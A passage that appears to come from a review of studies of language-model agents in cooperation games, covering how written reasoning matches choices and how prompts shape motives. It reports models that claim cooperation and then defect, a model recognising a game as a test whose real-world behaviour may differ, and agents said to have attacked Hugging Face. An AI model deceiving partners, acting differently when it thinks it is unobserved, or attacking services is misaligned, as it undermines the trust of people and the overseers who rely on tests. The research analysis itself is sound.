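The message score partly reflects whether an agent's words match its actions, but it also covers style and effectiveness, so it does not measure how often agents break promises. An agent with a low score may be clumsy rather than deceitful. Xie and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three measures than the models were. This is not obvious from the averages in the table, where the three scores differ by 7.2 points for people and only 2.5 for GPT-5.1. But a player whose three averages are similar may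 still be inconsistent within individual games.

Claude Opus 4.5, one of the players, also judged the reasoning, but the main findings held when the researchers changed the judge. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its choice, so they claim to measure only the quality and consistency of what it writes. They still think a model that claims to be cooperative and then defects is worth flagging, whatever the cause. For an agent looking for a partner, written reasoning is therefore more useful as a warning than as proof of good motives.

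### Motives that a prompt can change

The points in most of these games have no value outside the game, so a model that gives up 0.05 of an imaginary bonus may not give up its owner's money. Fable sometimes dismissed the private gain as synthetic in its written reasons, which suggests that it recognised the stakes were artificial. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in a real deal. Outside such games, agents may also cooperate for reasons that payoff tables don't include, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done.

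Behaviour also depends on how the prompt presents the game. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without assigning points, because numbers might encourage models to do arithmetic. Malenfant gave exact payoffs, and Sol's reasons were mostly arithmetic. Kundu and colleagues found that one sentence about similarity was enough to make several models cooperate.

The prompt can give a model its motive to defect. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, so the defection that followed may show obedience more than selfishness. In earlier work cited by Malenfant, Phelps and Russell gave models cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish roles and found that their behaviour changed to match. But training can override an instruction. Fable mostly put its partner's safety first, although it was told to consider its private payoff.

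GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best whatever the others did, but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. This looks more like a habit than a motive, so an agent that knew exactly what GPT-4o was trying to achieve would still have predicted its choice wrongly.

In the running example, what A learns about B's motives today still holds at the next swap. If the agents were language models, A would have to learn which model B runs on, what instructions B has and how B behaves in situations like theirs. B's owner could change the model or the instructions overnight, and B's record of fair swaps wouldn't show the change.
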